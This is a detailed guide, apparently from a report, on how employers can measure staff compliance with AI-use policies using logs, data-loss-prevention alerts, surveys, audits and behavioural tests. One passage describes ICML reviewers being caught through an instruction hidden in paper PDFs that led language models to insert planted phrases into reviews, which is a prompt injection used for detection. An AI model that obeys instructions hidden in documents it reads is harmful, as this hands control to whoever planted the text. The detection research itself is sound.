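Unapproved use is more likely to show up in web records. A company can log the sites its devices connect to and compare them with a catalogue of AI services. Canale and Soulis (2026) note in *Detecting Shadow AI* that Microsoft's tool for this recognises more than 31,000 applications but can't discover any missing from its catalogue. A network record shows that a laptop connected to ChatGPT but not what its owner typed. Network records usually omit laptops outside the office unless they send their traffic through the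 company's software, and they never include a personal phone on a mobile network. A visit to the site doesn't prove work use either, since people also use ChatGPT for personal tasks.

An inventory of installed software covers laptops wherever they are, but it doesn't show whether anyone uses the software. On one person's computer, Canale and Soulis found a background service belonging to Anthropic's Claude Desktop still running 18 days after anyone last opened the application. An employer who treated a running program as evidence of use would have counted that person as a user.

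Agents are harder to find than chatbots. An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out on the user's computer. An employee can build one from a few dozen lines of code without installing anything. Canale and Soulis tested two simple rules for flagging any program that keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands. Each rule flagged four of the nine ordinary programs in the test, because common developer tools also do this.

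Canale and Soulis's own detector also checks whether the remote service belongs to an AI provider. It found all 12 test agents in most of its runs and flagged none of the nine ordinary programs. With only nine such programs, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as one in three. The test also scanned the computer seconds after each agent started. In a separate trial, about one scan in three found an agent that worked on and off. Canale and Soulis advise stating in every report what the scan could not cover, so that readers don't assume there are no agents just because the scan found none.

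Many estimates of how much AI use escapes these records come from companies that sell security products. Canale and Soulis quote a vendor's claim that security teams know about only a third of their organisation's AI. The vendor benefits if that share looks small, so an employer shouldn't use the figure to scale up its own count.

### Data-loss-prevention alerts

Data-loss-prevention software scans what people paste, upload or email for signs of confidential material, such as card numbers or a label on a file. It can warn the employee, block the transfer or just record it. The resulting alerts are the closest thing most companies have to a record of whether staff keep client data out of prompts.

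The software detects recognizable patterns, which much confidential information lacks. It will probably miss "our client is about to buy its Danish rival" and may well flag a test spreadsheet full of invented card numbers. The monthly total of alerts can also include people who took precautions. If the software blocks a paste and the employee removes the names and tries again, she has followed the policy but is still counted as someone who tried to leak data.

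As with survey questions about rare acts, a small error rate can produce more false cases than true ones. If 200 of 20,000 monthly prompts contain client data, software that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest raises 180 correct alerts and 594 false ones. The number of alerts also changes when the IT department changes the detection rules, so a sudden rise may reflect only a new rule.

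### Permission records of AI agents

AI agents need permission to read a folder, send an email or run a command. Some agents ask each time, and others have standing permissions. Records of these permissions can confirm that an employee kept an agent out of the client files, or that someone approved an email before the agent sent it.

Canale and Soulis explain that many agents connect to other software through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and list those connections in settings files. The files stay on the computer when the agent isn't running, so an employer can read them at any time, but they show only what an agent could reach, not what it did. Approval records are more direct evidence of behaviour, but an employee who clicks "allow" sixty times in an afternoon has probably stopped reading the requests.

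Agents also make previously reliable records harder to interpret. Because an agent works with its user's access rights, a file server may record that a lawyer opened 300 client files when her agent opened 298 of them. If a survey asks how many she opened, she can truthfully answer two. An agent that runs in its provider's cloud may leave no trace on her laptop.

| Precaution | Most useful record | What the record leaves out |
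|---|---|---|
| Use only approved tools | Network and browser records | Personal phones and home computers |
| Use the company account | Sign-ins to the approved service | Personal accounts on other devices |
| Keep client data out of prompts | Stored prompts, data-loss-prevention alerts | Secrets with no recognisable pattern, and names that staff removed |
| Check output before using it | Clicks on cited links, as a weak hint | Whether anybody read or recalculated anything |
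| Say when AI helped | The finished document, set beside the usage log | Help from tools outside the log |
| Limit what an agent can do | Permission settings and approvals | Whether anybody read a request before approving it |

### Matching the same people over the same period

Checking answers against logs requires both from the same people. Argonne's study didn't match survey respondents to their own usage records, so it can't show how accurate their answers were. Of the respondents, 67% said they had used Argo, while the log showed fewer than 10% of staff using it each month. Both figures can be right, because the survey covered any past use and reached people through mailing lists and presentations, which probably attracted those already interested in AI.

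In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Microsoft researchers Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) compared survey answers with usage records. They sent the survey to 5,111 of the company's product managers. Of the 885 who replied, 731 let the researchers look at their records. How often people said they used generative AI had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the number of queries they had sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's workplace assistant. Parry and colleagues found almost the same correlation, 0.38, for phones and social media.

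The survey asked about all generative AI tools, but the log covered only Copilot, so the 0.37 reflects more than the managers' mistakes. A manager who used a different tool all day could truthfully answer "daily" and have hardly any Copilot queries. To avoid this, an employer should ask about the logged tool by name and ask about other tools separately.

The people who allow matching may also differ from those who refuse. Sehgal and colleagues found little difference in ChatGPT use between people who did and didn't share further records. But in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated their chat histories had used the chatbot longer and told it more about themselves than those who declined. The researchers corrected for this with a model that first estimates how likely each person is to donate. The model can adjust only for traits the researchers measured, which usually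 don't include an employee's wish to hide something.

Because people answer on different days, the employer has to check each answer about the last seven days against the log for the seven days before that person's reply. The log can also identify the forward telescoping described earlier. When someone reports an upload and the log has none in that week, the employer can check the few days before. An upload nine days before the reply suggests a mistake about the date, while no upload in the whole fortnight suggests that the person used another tool or answered carelessly.

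### Matching definitions and units

People and software can put the same prompt in different categories. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a language model classified students' ChatGPT conversations by purpose. According to its labels, 29% of students had used ChatGPT to draft text, while 17% said they had used AI for drafting. The figures were 23% and 14% for editing, and 56% and 46% for explaining concepts. Students may have forgotten some uses or been embarrassed to report them, but a student who pasted in one clumsy sentence might honestly not call that editing. The experiment can't separate these causes.

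Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the mismatch in their study may come from participants and the AI model understanding the categories differently, although the study described each one in plain language. An employer can test for this before the survey by writing ten invented prompts, asking a few staff which of them contain client data, and running them through the software. If staff and the software disagree about, for example, a phone number in an email signature, the employer should rewrite the survey question or the software's rule.

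Surveys and logs can also differ because a survey counts people, while an AI developer's records may count messages, conversations or tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 36.8% of students who used AI at an American college used it for help with coding. The study compares its survey results with Anthropic data that count conversations. A few heavy users can dominate such a count, as they did in the earlier example of checked documents, so two very different percentages can both be correct.

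Agents make the difference much larger. The JetBrains gateway recorded 3.1 million calls from 406 engineers in 41 days, or about 186 per engineer per day including weekends. Engineers almost certainly didn't type that many requests, since an agent can make many calls after a single instruction. The median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received, mostly earlier material that the agent resent, so a large token count doesn't mean an engineer disclosed a lot of information.

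A log sample designed to measure what people use AI for can miss unsafe prompts. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, studied what people use Microsoft 365 Copilot for by classifying one randomly chosen prompt from each conversation. That is a sensible way to find out how common each kind of work is, but if an employee pastes client data into one of ten prompts in a conversation, the method has a one in ten chance of picking that prompt.

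The simplest solution is to convert the log into the survey's unit by recording whether the log shows at least one upload by each person in the period. The software's errors then matter more because, as with the Prolific workers, a single false flag mislabels the person. If the software wrongly flags 0.5% of safe prompts, someone who sends 20 a month has about a 10% chance of a false flag, and someone who sends 400 has about an 87% chance. The heavier user would look about nine times as risky even if neither had done anything wrong. A reviewer can remove most false alarms but has to read the flagged prompts to do so.

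### What a matched comparison produces

Suppose a company asks 500 employees whether they uploaded a client document to its approved assistant in the last seven days. With their prior consent, it compares each employee's answer with the assistant's log.

| | Log shows an upload | Log shows no upload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Said no | 40 | 380 | 420 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

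The survey question has a sensitivity of 60% (60 of 100) and a specificity of 95% (380 of 400). The total of 80 looks close to the true 100 only because 20 mistaken admissions offset half of the 40 missing ones. Without matching answers to logs, the company would overestimate the survey's accuracy.

If ten of the 20 people who said yes without a matching record had misread the question, they may have been honestly reporting uploads to another tool, which the log didn't record. At least 110 people would then have uploaded a document to some AI tool, and anyone who used another tool and said no would be counted in neither source. The log is therefore a good check on answers about the approved assistant, but it can't give the true figure for all AI use.

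Staff may answer differently when they expect their answers to be checked, so a sensitivity measured under those conditions may not apply to the company's ordinary survey. It is better to ask the questions in the usual way and request permission on the last page to match the answers to the logs.

### Linking answers to conversations without reading them

An employer that wants to know what staff typed could read fewer of their prompts by using a method from OpenAI. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people who feel attached to ChatGPT talk to it differently. The researchers gave users of its voice mode a short survey and linked each of the 4,076 responses to the user's internal ID. Automated classifiers then labelled the same users' conversations, for example as showing loneliness or affection. The researchers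 kept only the labels, and nobody read the conversations.

The comparison covered about 400 people who had answered the survey and had enough conversations in English. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations that classifiers labeled as showing affection or seeking support. The survey and the labels therefore agreed about groups of users, but the researchers treat the labels as descriptive statistics, not as a precise account of any one conversation. They also warn that the classifiers are more likely to flag long conversations by mistake.

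An employer could use such labels in the confidential matching described earlier, where an outside researcher holds the key. The software would return only "upload" or "no upload" for each employee's code, and the company would receive the four numbers in the middle of the table. Somebody would still have to measure the software's error rate by comparing its labels with a person's judgement. Testing it on invented prompts, or on real ones that volunteers have agreed to share, would avoid opening other employees' prompts.

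Argonne's approach protects staff more, because nobody can misuse text that the system never stored, but employers can learn less from it. An employer that only needs to know whether people use the approved tool should keep a log like Argonne's. Labels are worth the extra risk only if the employer needs to know what went into the prompts. Even a label can be sensitive, so the software should produce only the ones the employer needs.

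### When to believe the log

A log records an act when it happens, so memory and embarrassment can't distort it. It also includes people who ignore surveys, as 83% of the Microsoft product managers did. Logs can also show small differences between groups that a survey of a few thousand people could not estimate. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations that had bought the enterprise version of ChatGPT. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior staff, and marketing and communications staff sent more than executives. For questions about the approved tool, the log is better evidence than employees' answers.

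AI developers' logs still have limits as a guide to workplace behaviour. OpenAI and Microsoft sell the products they studied and benefit from showing that people use them widely. Chatterji and colleagues had no data on personal accounts. Counts and colleagues left out use inside applications such as Outlook, as well as data subject to European storage rules. Neither study measured what precautions users took.

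Logs are most complete for the staff who follow the rules, which is the argument against relying on them. Suppose two firms have 1,000 staff each. One provides a good AI assistant that 500 people use, and its log shows 50 of them uploading client documents against the policy. The other bans AI, and 200 of its staff use free chatbots on their phones. The second firm looks compliant because its log is empty. An anonymous survey would probably reveal some of this use, even if many of the 200 denied it.

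People also sometimes admit what an observer misses. The students in the learning experiment later took a test that banned AI and other outside help. Earlier access to AI added 5.6 percentage points to the share of students whom supervisors saw breaking the rules, and 9.6 points to the share who admitted breaking them. Those students risked little by admitting it, but employees may risk more.

### Legal limits on monitoring staff

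Recording what employees do is surveillance, and the law in many places treats it that way. Canale and Soulis summarise the rules in Europe and France, which are among the strictest. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer must have a legal basis for the monitoring, collect no more than the purpose requires and tell staff about it. If the monitoring is likely to put employees' rights at high risk, the employer must first assess whether it is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise assuming that hourly scans of every laptop need such an assessment.

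In France, employers must tell staff about a monitoring device before it collects data about them. Companies with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council, which represents staff. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to rule out less intrusive methods. This is Canale and Soulis's reading of the rules, and employers should check their own regulator's current guidance before relying on it.

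An employee's consent may not be a sufficient legal basis for matching answers to logs. Canale and Soulis point out that employees' consent is rarely free, since they may fear the consequences of refusing. They suggest that a private company would normally rely instead on its legitimate interest in protecting its systems. The 731 Microsoft managers who agreed to share their records might therefore not be a model for a European employer, although asking permission is still a good way to treat people. The employer can let staff opt out of matching whatever its legal basis.

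The requirement to use the least intrusive method favours checking a small group. To estimate the sensitivity of a survey question, a company might need matched records for a few hundred people over one week, and it could delete them after counting the four groups. Keeping everyone's prompts for a year would be much harder to justify. Records without text can also reveal more than they seem to because, as Canale and Soulis note, an hourly record that a tool is active shows when its user works.

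Prompts can reveal even more. Counts and colleagues estimate that about 10% of Copilot Chat use is for personal purposes. An employer who reads 20,000 prompts might therefore read about 2,000 personal ones, some perhaps about an illness or a job application. Microsoft's researchers had no access to the raw conversations and published only totals covering at least five users from five customer organisations. An employer can apply the same minimum group size to log totals as to its survey results.

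### How monitoring changes what people do

Staff who learn that the company checks logs may stop breaking the rules, or they may break them where the company doesn't check. Canale and Soulis argue that when an organisation blocks tools it doesn't understand, people move to personal devices and the organisation loses even the partial record it had. That is plausible, but they didn't measure anyone's behaviour before and after a block.

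Suppose 100 employees break their company's rules by uploading client documents to its approved assistant. The company announces that it will review the logs, and the next month's log shows 50 people doing so. If 40 of the other 50 have switched to free chatbots on their phones, only ten have stopped. The log shows a 50% fall when the real fall is 10%, and 40 people now send client documents to services the company has no contract with.

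Logs can also become inflated when employers reward AI use, because staff who know their logs are scored face the same pressures as they do when answering a survey. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dashboard, built by a Meta employee, on which staff competed to use the most tokens. They also say that Salesforce has set minimum monthly spending targets. Some reports describe staff running up their usage to look good, though Agarwal and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal. In the Microsoft study, a product manager complained of "too much of a visibility game" in which colleagues publicised the smallest AI experience to appear relevant.

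An employer can test for displacement with an experiment. It first tells all staff what it records, as the law may require. Then it picks half of its teams at random and reminds them that it reviews AI logs. A month later, it compares the two halves' logged uploads and their answers to an anonymous survey question about using personal devices for client work. The reminded staff might be less likely to have a logged upload (5% against 10%) but more likely to report using personal devices for client work (8% against 4%). In that case, much of the apparent improvement may be uploads that moved to personal devices. With 500 replies from each half, the margin of error on the four-point difference in reported device use would be about three points, or somewhat more because the employer randomly selected teams instead of individuals.

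Canale and Soulis propose notifying employees when they use an unapproved AI agent instead of monitoring them silently. When their software detects such an agent, it shows the user the company's policy and the approved alternatives in a notice that the user must acknowledge. They haven't yet tried it on a workforce, and they warn that repeated notices may tire people. The acknowledgement is weak evidence of behaviour because someone can click it and keep using the agent, but a drop in detections after the notice would be worth checking against the anonymous survey.

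## Auditing a sample and testing behaviour

A log can show that a consultant clicked a link in an AI-drafted report, but somebody has to read both the report and the linked page to find out whether the page supports the report. In an audit, a person other than the author does this for a sample of finished work. Audits can also catch AI use that logs miss, because a source invented by a chatbot on an employee's phone still appears in the finished report.

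Some security precautions leave no electronic trace, so researchers have to use observers. Warkentin, in *Future InfoSec Research*, gives the examples of shredding documents and closing the door before discussing a customer's details, which a supervisor can see. Checking AI output is harder to observe because a supervisor can't easily tell careful reading from staring at a screen, so an auditor has to rely on whatever evidence the checking left.

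### Deciding what counts as a breach

The rule "Staff must check AI output" is too vague to audit. The auditor needs a rule that two people working independently could apply to the same document and get the same result, such as "a document fails if any source it cites does not exist or does not support the sentence that cites it".

Even this rule detects mistakes rather than missing checks. An author who checked nothing can pass because chatbots get many citations right, while one who opened every source may fail after misreading one. To estimate how many authors checked, the auditor also needs evidence of checking, such as saved copies of the sources or earlier versions of the document that show corrections. The auditor can also ask the author to find the passage that supports a claim, which is quick for someone who has read it.

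Often an auditor will find no evidence of whether anyone checked a document. Suppose one examines 60 AI-assisted documents and finds signs of checking in 33, signs that nobody checked in 9, and nothing useful in 18. The firm can then say that authors checked between 55% and 85% of the documents. Leaving out the 18 unclear cases would give 79%, but that assumes authors checked them as often as the others. Because checking tends to leave traces, authors probably checked the unclear documents less often, which would put the true figure below 79%.

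### Drawing the sample

The auditor should draw documents at random from everything the firm sent out in the period. A sample of documents that staff labelled as AI-assisted would miss anyone who hides their AI use, and a sample from the approved tool's log would miss AI use on phones. The disadvantage of random sampling is that many of the documents will contain no AI text. Choosing documents that look suspicious is a good way to find breaches, but the share of breaches among them is a poor guide to the share among the rest.

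If a few heavy users send most of the AI-assisted documents, as in the earlier example, a random sample of documents will come mostly from them. Such a sample suits a client who wants to know how reliable the firm's documents are. A manager deciding how many staff need training should instead pick people at random and audit one or two documents from each.

### Two auditors and how often they agree

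Two people should judge every document without seeing each other's verdicts or the author's survey answers. An auditor who knows that the author claimed to have checked everything may be more likely to accept a doubtful citation.

Suppose two auditors judge 100 documents. They both call 6 of them breaches and 84 clean, and each flags another 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the documents, which sounds impressive. But each flagged only 11, and two people who flagged 11 documents at random would agree on about 80%, because most documents would escape both. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

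κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.900 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.49, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreement matters in practice because the breach rate is 6% if both auditors have to agree and 16% if one is enough. The auditors should discuss the ten disputed documents and rewrite the rule if it caused the disagreement, but they should report the kappa from before the discussion.

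Two auditors can also agree and both be wrong. If neither knows that the firm treats phone numbers as client data, both will pass documents that contain them. The firm can check for such errors by adding ten documents with known breaches to the sample without telling the auditors. If they find only seven, they are probably missing breaches in the other documents too.

### How security researchers have assessed staff

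Researchers who study whether employees follow security rules have seldom observed the employees' behaviour. *A systematic literature review of how cybersecurity-related behavior has been assessed* (Kannelønning and Katsikas, 2023) searched six databases for work published between 2001 and 2022, and kept 26 articles from an initial 2,153 records. Of the 24 articles that showed how behaviour had been assessed, 22 relied mainly on self-assessment, and 17 used only a questionnaire.

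Only two of the 24 articles used objective data, and only one of those recorded what employees did. The other used software to classify people's facial expressions as positive, neutral or negative, which measures how they feel about a policy rather than whether they follow it.

Many of the other studies tried to reduce bias only by promising anonymity. Kannelønning and Katsikas cite later work that found signs of social desirability bias in answers to the Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire, the most common of the named questionnaires. They recommend combining questionnaires with an objective measure, such as a phishing test, and using both on staff and managers from the same organisation.

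### Good intentions and phishing links

The one exception was *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links* (Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues, 2020), which compared American hospital staff's survey answers with their behaviour in a simulated phishing test. In such a test, a security company sends staff a fake scam email and records who clicks the link. About six weeks after the test, the researchers asked the same people how far they agreed with the statement "I intend to follow the information security policies and practices at work."

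Among the 397 people analysed, intention was not significantly related to clicking (coefficient about −0.03, where 0 means no relationship). Of the factors the researchers expected to matter, only workload was significantly related to clicking, and the whole model explained about 4% of the variation in who clicked.

Stated intention could hardly have predicted much, because nearly everybody claimed to have it. The average answer was 6.69 out of 7. Clickers made up 58% of the sample because the researchers deliberately surveyed many of them. Even if everyone who hadn't clicked gave the top score, the clickers would still have averaged about 6.5. A compliance team that reported the overall average as evidence of safe behaviour would be describing a group in which most people had just failed the test.

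The study is a harsh test of self-reports, since it compared a general intention, rather than an account of past behaviour, with a single click. Only about 13% of the employees who received the survey are in the analysis. The study still shows that a statement of commitment, which is what many annual attestations amount to, reveals little about what employees do when they are busy. Workman, Bommer and Straub (2008), in *Security lapses and the omission of information security measures*, call this the "knowing-doing" gap, meaning that people know how to protect their systems but fail to do so.

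Jalali and colleagues also matched answers to behaviour without collecting names. The hospitals' IT departments knew who had clicked, so they sent one survey link to the clickers and another to everybody else. The researchers could tell which group an answer came from but not which person. An employer could do the same after a test or an audit, with an outside researcher receiving the answers, and use those from the group that broke the rule to calculate the question's sensitivity. Staff who compare links may notice that there are two, and each group has to be large enough to hide individuals. At a breach rate of 11%, finding 80 people who broke a rule would mean auditing more than 700 documents, so the method suits a test that takes little work better than an audit.

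### What simulated phishing can and can't measure

Simulated phishing is the best-developed behavioural test in security, and employers use it on a large scale. Gordon, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions*, analysed more than 2.9 million simulated emails sent to staff at six hospitals. The median click rate was 16.7%.

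A phishing test's click rate means little unless we know how convincing the email was. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* (Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at an Italian hospital with over 6,000 staff. The hospital randomly assigned staff to receive either a generic, badly written email about a quarantined message or one about the mandatory online training that many of them still had to finish. Only 7% clicked in the generic email, while 55% clicked in the tailored one. The staff were equally careful in both groups, so the hospital could have reported either figure as its "click rate".

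The next tailored email, about a Christmas bonus, had a click rate of 21%. Most of this apparently large improvement came from an upgraded filter, which had sent 1,600 of the 2,700 emails to the junk folder. About 51% of the 1,100 that reached an inbox led to a click. A board comparing click rates over time needs to know whether the bait and the filter stayed the same.

Gordon and colleagues found that repeated phishing simulations were associated with lower odds of clicking. Staff may have become more careful or learned to recognise the tests. Each simulation also measures behaviour only once. Warkentin describes a longer test in which researchers gave people a desktop security program to run every week and recorded when someone went ten days without using it. An employer could track other precautions that should become habits in the same way.

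Staff often resent these tests. After the bonus email, some of the Italian employees complained to their unions, which asked management to stop the emails because no such bonus existed. The hospital cancelled the second half of that campaign. Rizzoni and colleagues recommend involving human resources, the data protection officer and the unions in the planning, while telling as few people as possible when the emails will go out. They also advise finishing quickly, since two or three days was long enough for colleagues to warn one another. The consultancy that ran the test gave the hospital only summary results, so managers couldn't identify who had clicked.

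### Planting errors for staff to catch

The nearest equivalent for AI is a planted error. Software alters a small random share of AI drafts before employees see them, for example by replacing a real citation with an invented one or changing a total so that it no longer matches the column above it. The employer then records whether the employee corrects the error. If nobody does, the software has to restore the right version before the document leaves the firm.

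The phishing results show why the employer must first measure how hard each error is to find. It can give the altered drafts to a separate group of staff and tell them to look for mistakes. Suppose 90% of this group find the invented citation, but only 45% of staff correct it in their ordinary work. If everyone who checks citations finds the error as often as the separate group did, and nobody else notices it, then 0.45 / 0.90, or 50%, of staff checked. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because people look harder when they know there is a mistake. If 80% of the same staff had said in a survey that they opened the cited sources, that figure would still look too high.

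Planting several kinds of error over several weeks avoids judging people on one bad afternoon. It also shows which checks staff skip, because somebody who always recalculates totals may never open a source. The employer should also count how often staff "correct" things that were right, since a person who changes half the figures in a draft may remove the planted error by chance.

A similar test can cover client data. The employer creates a file about an invented client, whose name appears nowhere else, and asks staff to summarise it with AI under the normal rules. If the name turns up in the prompt log, the employee didn't remove it. The test can't detect staff who type the file into a chatbot on their phones, and staff who recognise the test may be more careful than usual.

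Planted errors have had much less testing than fake phishing emails, and they carry more risk. If the software fails to restore the correct total, a client may receive an error that the employer planted. Hospitals and engineering firms should use copies of past work instead of live documents.

### Promises not to use AI

Academic conferences have run some of the clearest checks on promises about AI use, because reviewers and authors agree to explicit rules. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two rules for its reviewers. One banned language models altogether, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. ICML applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either rule. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, breaking the rule could lead to the rejection of a reviewer's own papers.

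*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), written by the conference's chairs, describes how they checked. Each paper's PDF contained an instruction, hidden from human readers but visible to a language model, to include two particular phrases in the review. The chairs drew the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. They found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. After a person had inspected every case, the conference rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of those reviewers.

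The accusations are very likely to be correct. ICML based its check on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), co-written by Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair. The method limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole set, which the chairs calculated as 0.0001. Some reviewers also wrote to the chairs to accept responsibility.

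The check missed many more people than it wrongly accused. Most of the models tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but the check worked only if the reviewer gave the PDF to the model and used its output. Reviewers who rewrote the output or had heard about the trick could avoid detection, and the trick was public for almost the whole review period. The chairs acknowledge that the check may have caught only the most careless use.

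The 795 reviews were about 1% of all the conference's reviews, including those written under the permissive rule, so the share of reviews by people who had promised not to use AI must be higher. If half of all reviews came under the ban, for example, it would be about 2%. Both figures are minimums, but they show that some people will break a rule they accepted voluntarily, even when they have a lot to lose.

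Authors who submitted to the 2026 track for argumentative "position papers" at another machine learning conference, NeurIPS, made a similar promise. They had to say how they had used AI and attest that it had done no more than copy-editing or similar minor changes. The organisers ran 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a text into passages and estimates whether AI wrote each one (NeurIPS, 2026). They rejected 178 papers (18.4%) outright and required authors to prove that another 123 (12.7%) had followed the rule.

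Previous audits put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper out of 969. The detector scored all 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT's release, below 50%. Texts that people wrote and AI then edited are harder to classify. The organisers tried several kinds of permitted editing on ten short passages, and Pangram flagged none of the results. With only ten passages for each kind of editing, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 30%. The organisers allowed for some of this uncertainty by rejecting papers only if the detector flagged a large share of the text.

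Papers scoring between 50% and 80% faced automatic rejection if their authors had said they used no AI or had left out the declaration, and 22 papers fell into this group. Papers with the same scores were safer if their authors had disclosed using AI. Employers instead penalise disclosure when they make employees who admit using AI fill in a longer form.

NeurIPS also required authors who appealed to share a version history showing the paper before AI edited it, straight after the main AI edits, and as submitted. They had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that a person had checked the result. Many companies' document systems already save earlier versions, so an auditor could ask for the same evidence without giving staff extra work.

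### Disclosures compared with detectors

Journals have been asking authors to disclose AI use for longer, and few do. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale analysed submissions to the ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). A detector found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report in *Nature* that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use, although the publisher required it.

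The words "their use" suggest that the 25% is a share of authors who used AI, in which case three-quarters or more did not disclose it. If it were a share of all authors, the disclosure and detection rates would roughly match and could be explained without anyone hiding their use.

Some authors who didn't disclose AI use may not have broken the rules as they understood them. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) points to a distinction between stylistic copy-editing, which authors don't have to disclose, and generating text, which they do. The detector used on the AACR submissions couldn't tell editing, translation and original AI writing apart. An employer that exempts "light editing" from its disclosure rule will have the same difficulty.

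A detector can also miss AI use that the author admits. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports the results of running a detector on publications in *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal. As of March 2025, the detector classified 11.2% of publications as containing AI text, while only a small number included the required acknowledgement. But it flagged just 40% of the papers whose authors had declared AI use. Some of those authors may have used AI so lightly that it wrote little of the text.

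The table compares the error rates of the four checks.

| Check | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| ICML's hidden phrases | 0.01% chance of even one wrong flag among all the reviews checked | Under 20% for most models if the reviewer used the PDF, and nearly everyone who avoided the trick |
| NeurIPS's detector | Under 0.1% in earlier audits | 3 of 10 test papers written by ChatGPT, at the 90% threshold |
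| Evanko and Di Natale's detector | 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT | No figure |
| *JAMA Network Open* check | 0–2.2% of articles a month from before AI tools became popular | 60% of papers that declared AI use |

All four checks wrongly flag few texts, so they are good evidence that some promises are false. Even so, if the false-alarm rate for *JAMA Network Open* is at the top of its range, 2.2%, up to about a fifth of the flagged articles could be false alarms. Where the miss rate is known, misses are much more common than false alarms, so the checks are poor at showing how many promises are true.

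Detectors are less useful to employers that allow AI, because AI text in a report doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. They could only help these employers check whether staff disclose AI use. An employer shouldn't discipline anyone because of a detector's score alone.

### Making disclosure easier and more specific

Low disclosure rates partly reflect whether anyone asked. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) counted explicit statements of AI use by having a person read each document that a search rule had flagged. The share of engineering articles with a statement was zero up to 2022 and 3.7% in 2025. It was 7.0% at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration, and 1.4% at Wiley. None of the sampled articles from the American Chemical Society or the Royal Society of Chemistry had one. Elsevier's higher rate may reflect its request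 for a declaration rather than greater use of AI.

Disclosure is far more common at computer science conferences that make it part of submission. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and 40% of those at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. ICLR authors also had a reason to disclose, because the conference said it would reject papers that didn't disclose extensive use of language models.

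Collecting many statements doesn't guarantee much information. In 95 unrelated ICLR submissions, the same wording declared that the language model had only improved the writing. That is under 1% of the roughly 12,600 ICLR statements, but the count misses authors who changed a word or two in a borrowed statement. Corporate attestations are usually identical by design, so nobody can tell which signatories thought about the words. An employer will learn more by asking on the cover sheet which tool the author used and in which sections, because an auditor can compare those answers with earlier versions of the document.

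### Warning effects, small numbers and cost

Staff who expect an audit may behave better for a while. When the AACR banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023, the number of reviews with detected AI text fell from 46 to 34 in one quarter and then resumed its steady rise. (Evanko and Di Natale describe the drop as more than half, but by their counts it was about 26%.) With so few cases, some of the fall could be chance. An employer can get a fair baseline by sampling work that staff finished before anyone announced the audit. Later audits will measure how staff behave when they expect to be audited, which is useful as long as the auditors report it that way.

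Audits are also slow. If two auditors each spend half an hour on each of 100 documents, the audit takes 100 hours of skilled time. Repeating it every quarter takes 400 hours a year, more than the 320 that the rotating survey of 1,200 staff would take. Each audit would give only a rough estimate of the breach rate. If the auditors agree on 11 breaches in 100 documents, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, so the firm couldn't tell whether a rise to 14% in the next quarter was real, and it couldn't compare its departments.

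A larger sample reduces sampling uncertainty but not the auditors' mistakes. An auditor who checks 500 documents will get tired and start skimming, just like the staff being audited, and may be tempted to ask a chatbot to check the citations. Most firms will do better to audit a small sample carefully and use the results to correct the answers from a much larger survey.

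## Combining answers and checks into one estimate

A small number of checks can correct a large survey. In an invented example, a firm asks all 2,000 of its employees whether they put client data into an unapproved AI tool last quarter. Of the 1,600 who answer, 80 say yes, so the reported rate is 5%. An outside researcher, who holds the key linking answers to names, gives the firm's auditors a list of people to check without telling them what anyone answered. The list contains all 80 who said yes and 150 drawn at random from the 1,520 who said no. The auditors confirm a breach for 72 of the 80 and find one for 18 (12%) of the 150.

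If the same 12% applies to everyone who said no, about 182 of the 1,520 had broken the rule. Adding the 72 confirmed admissions gives about 254 people, or 15.9% of those who answered.

| | Broke the rule | Kept the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Said no | 182 | 1,338 | 1,520 |
| Total | 254 | 1,346 | 1,600 |

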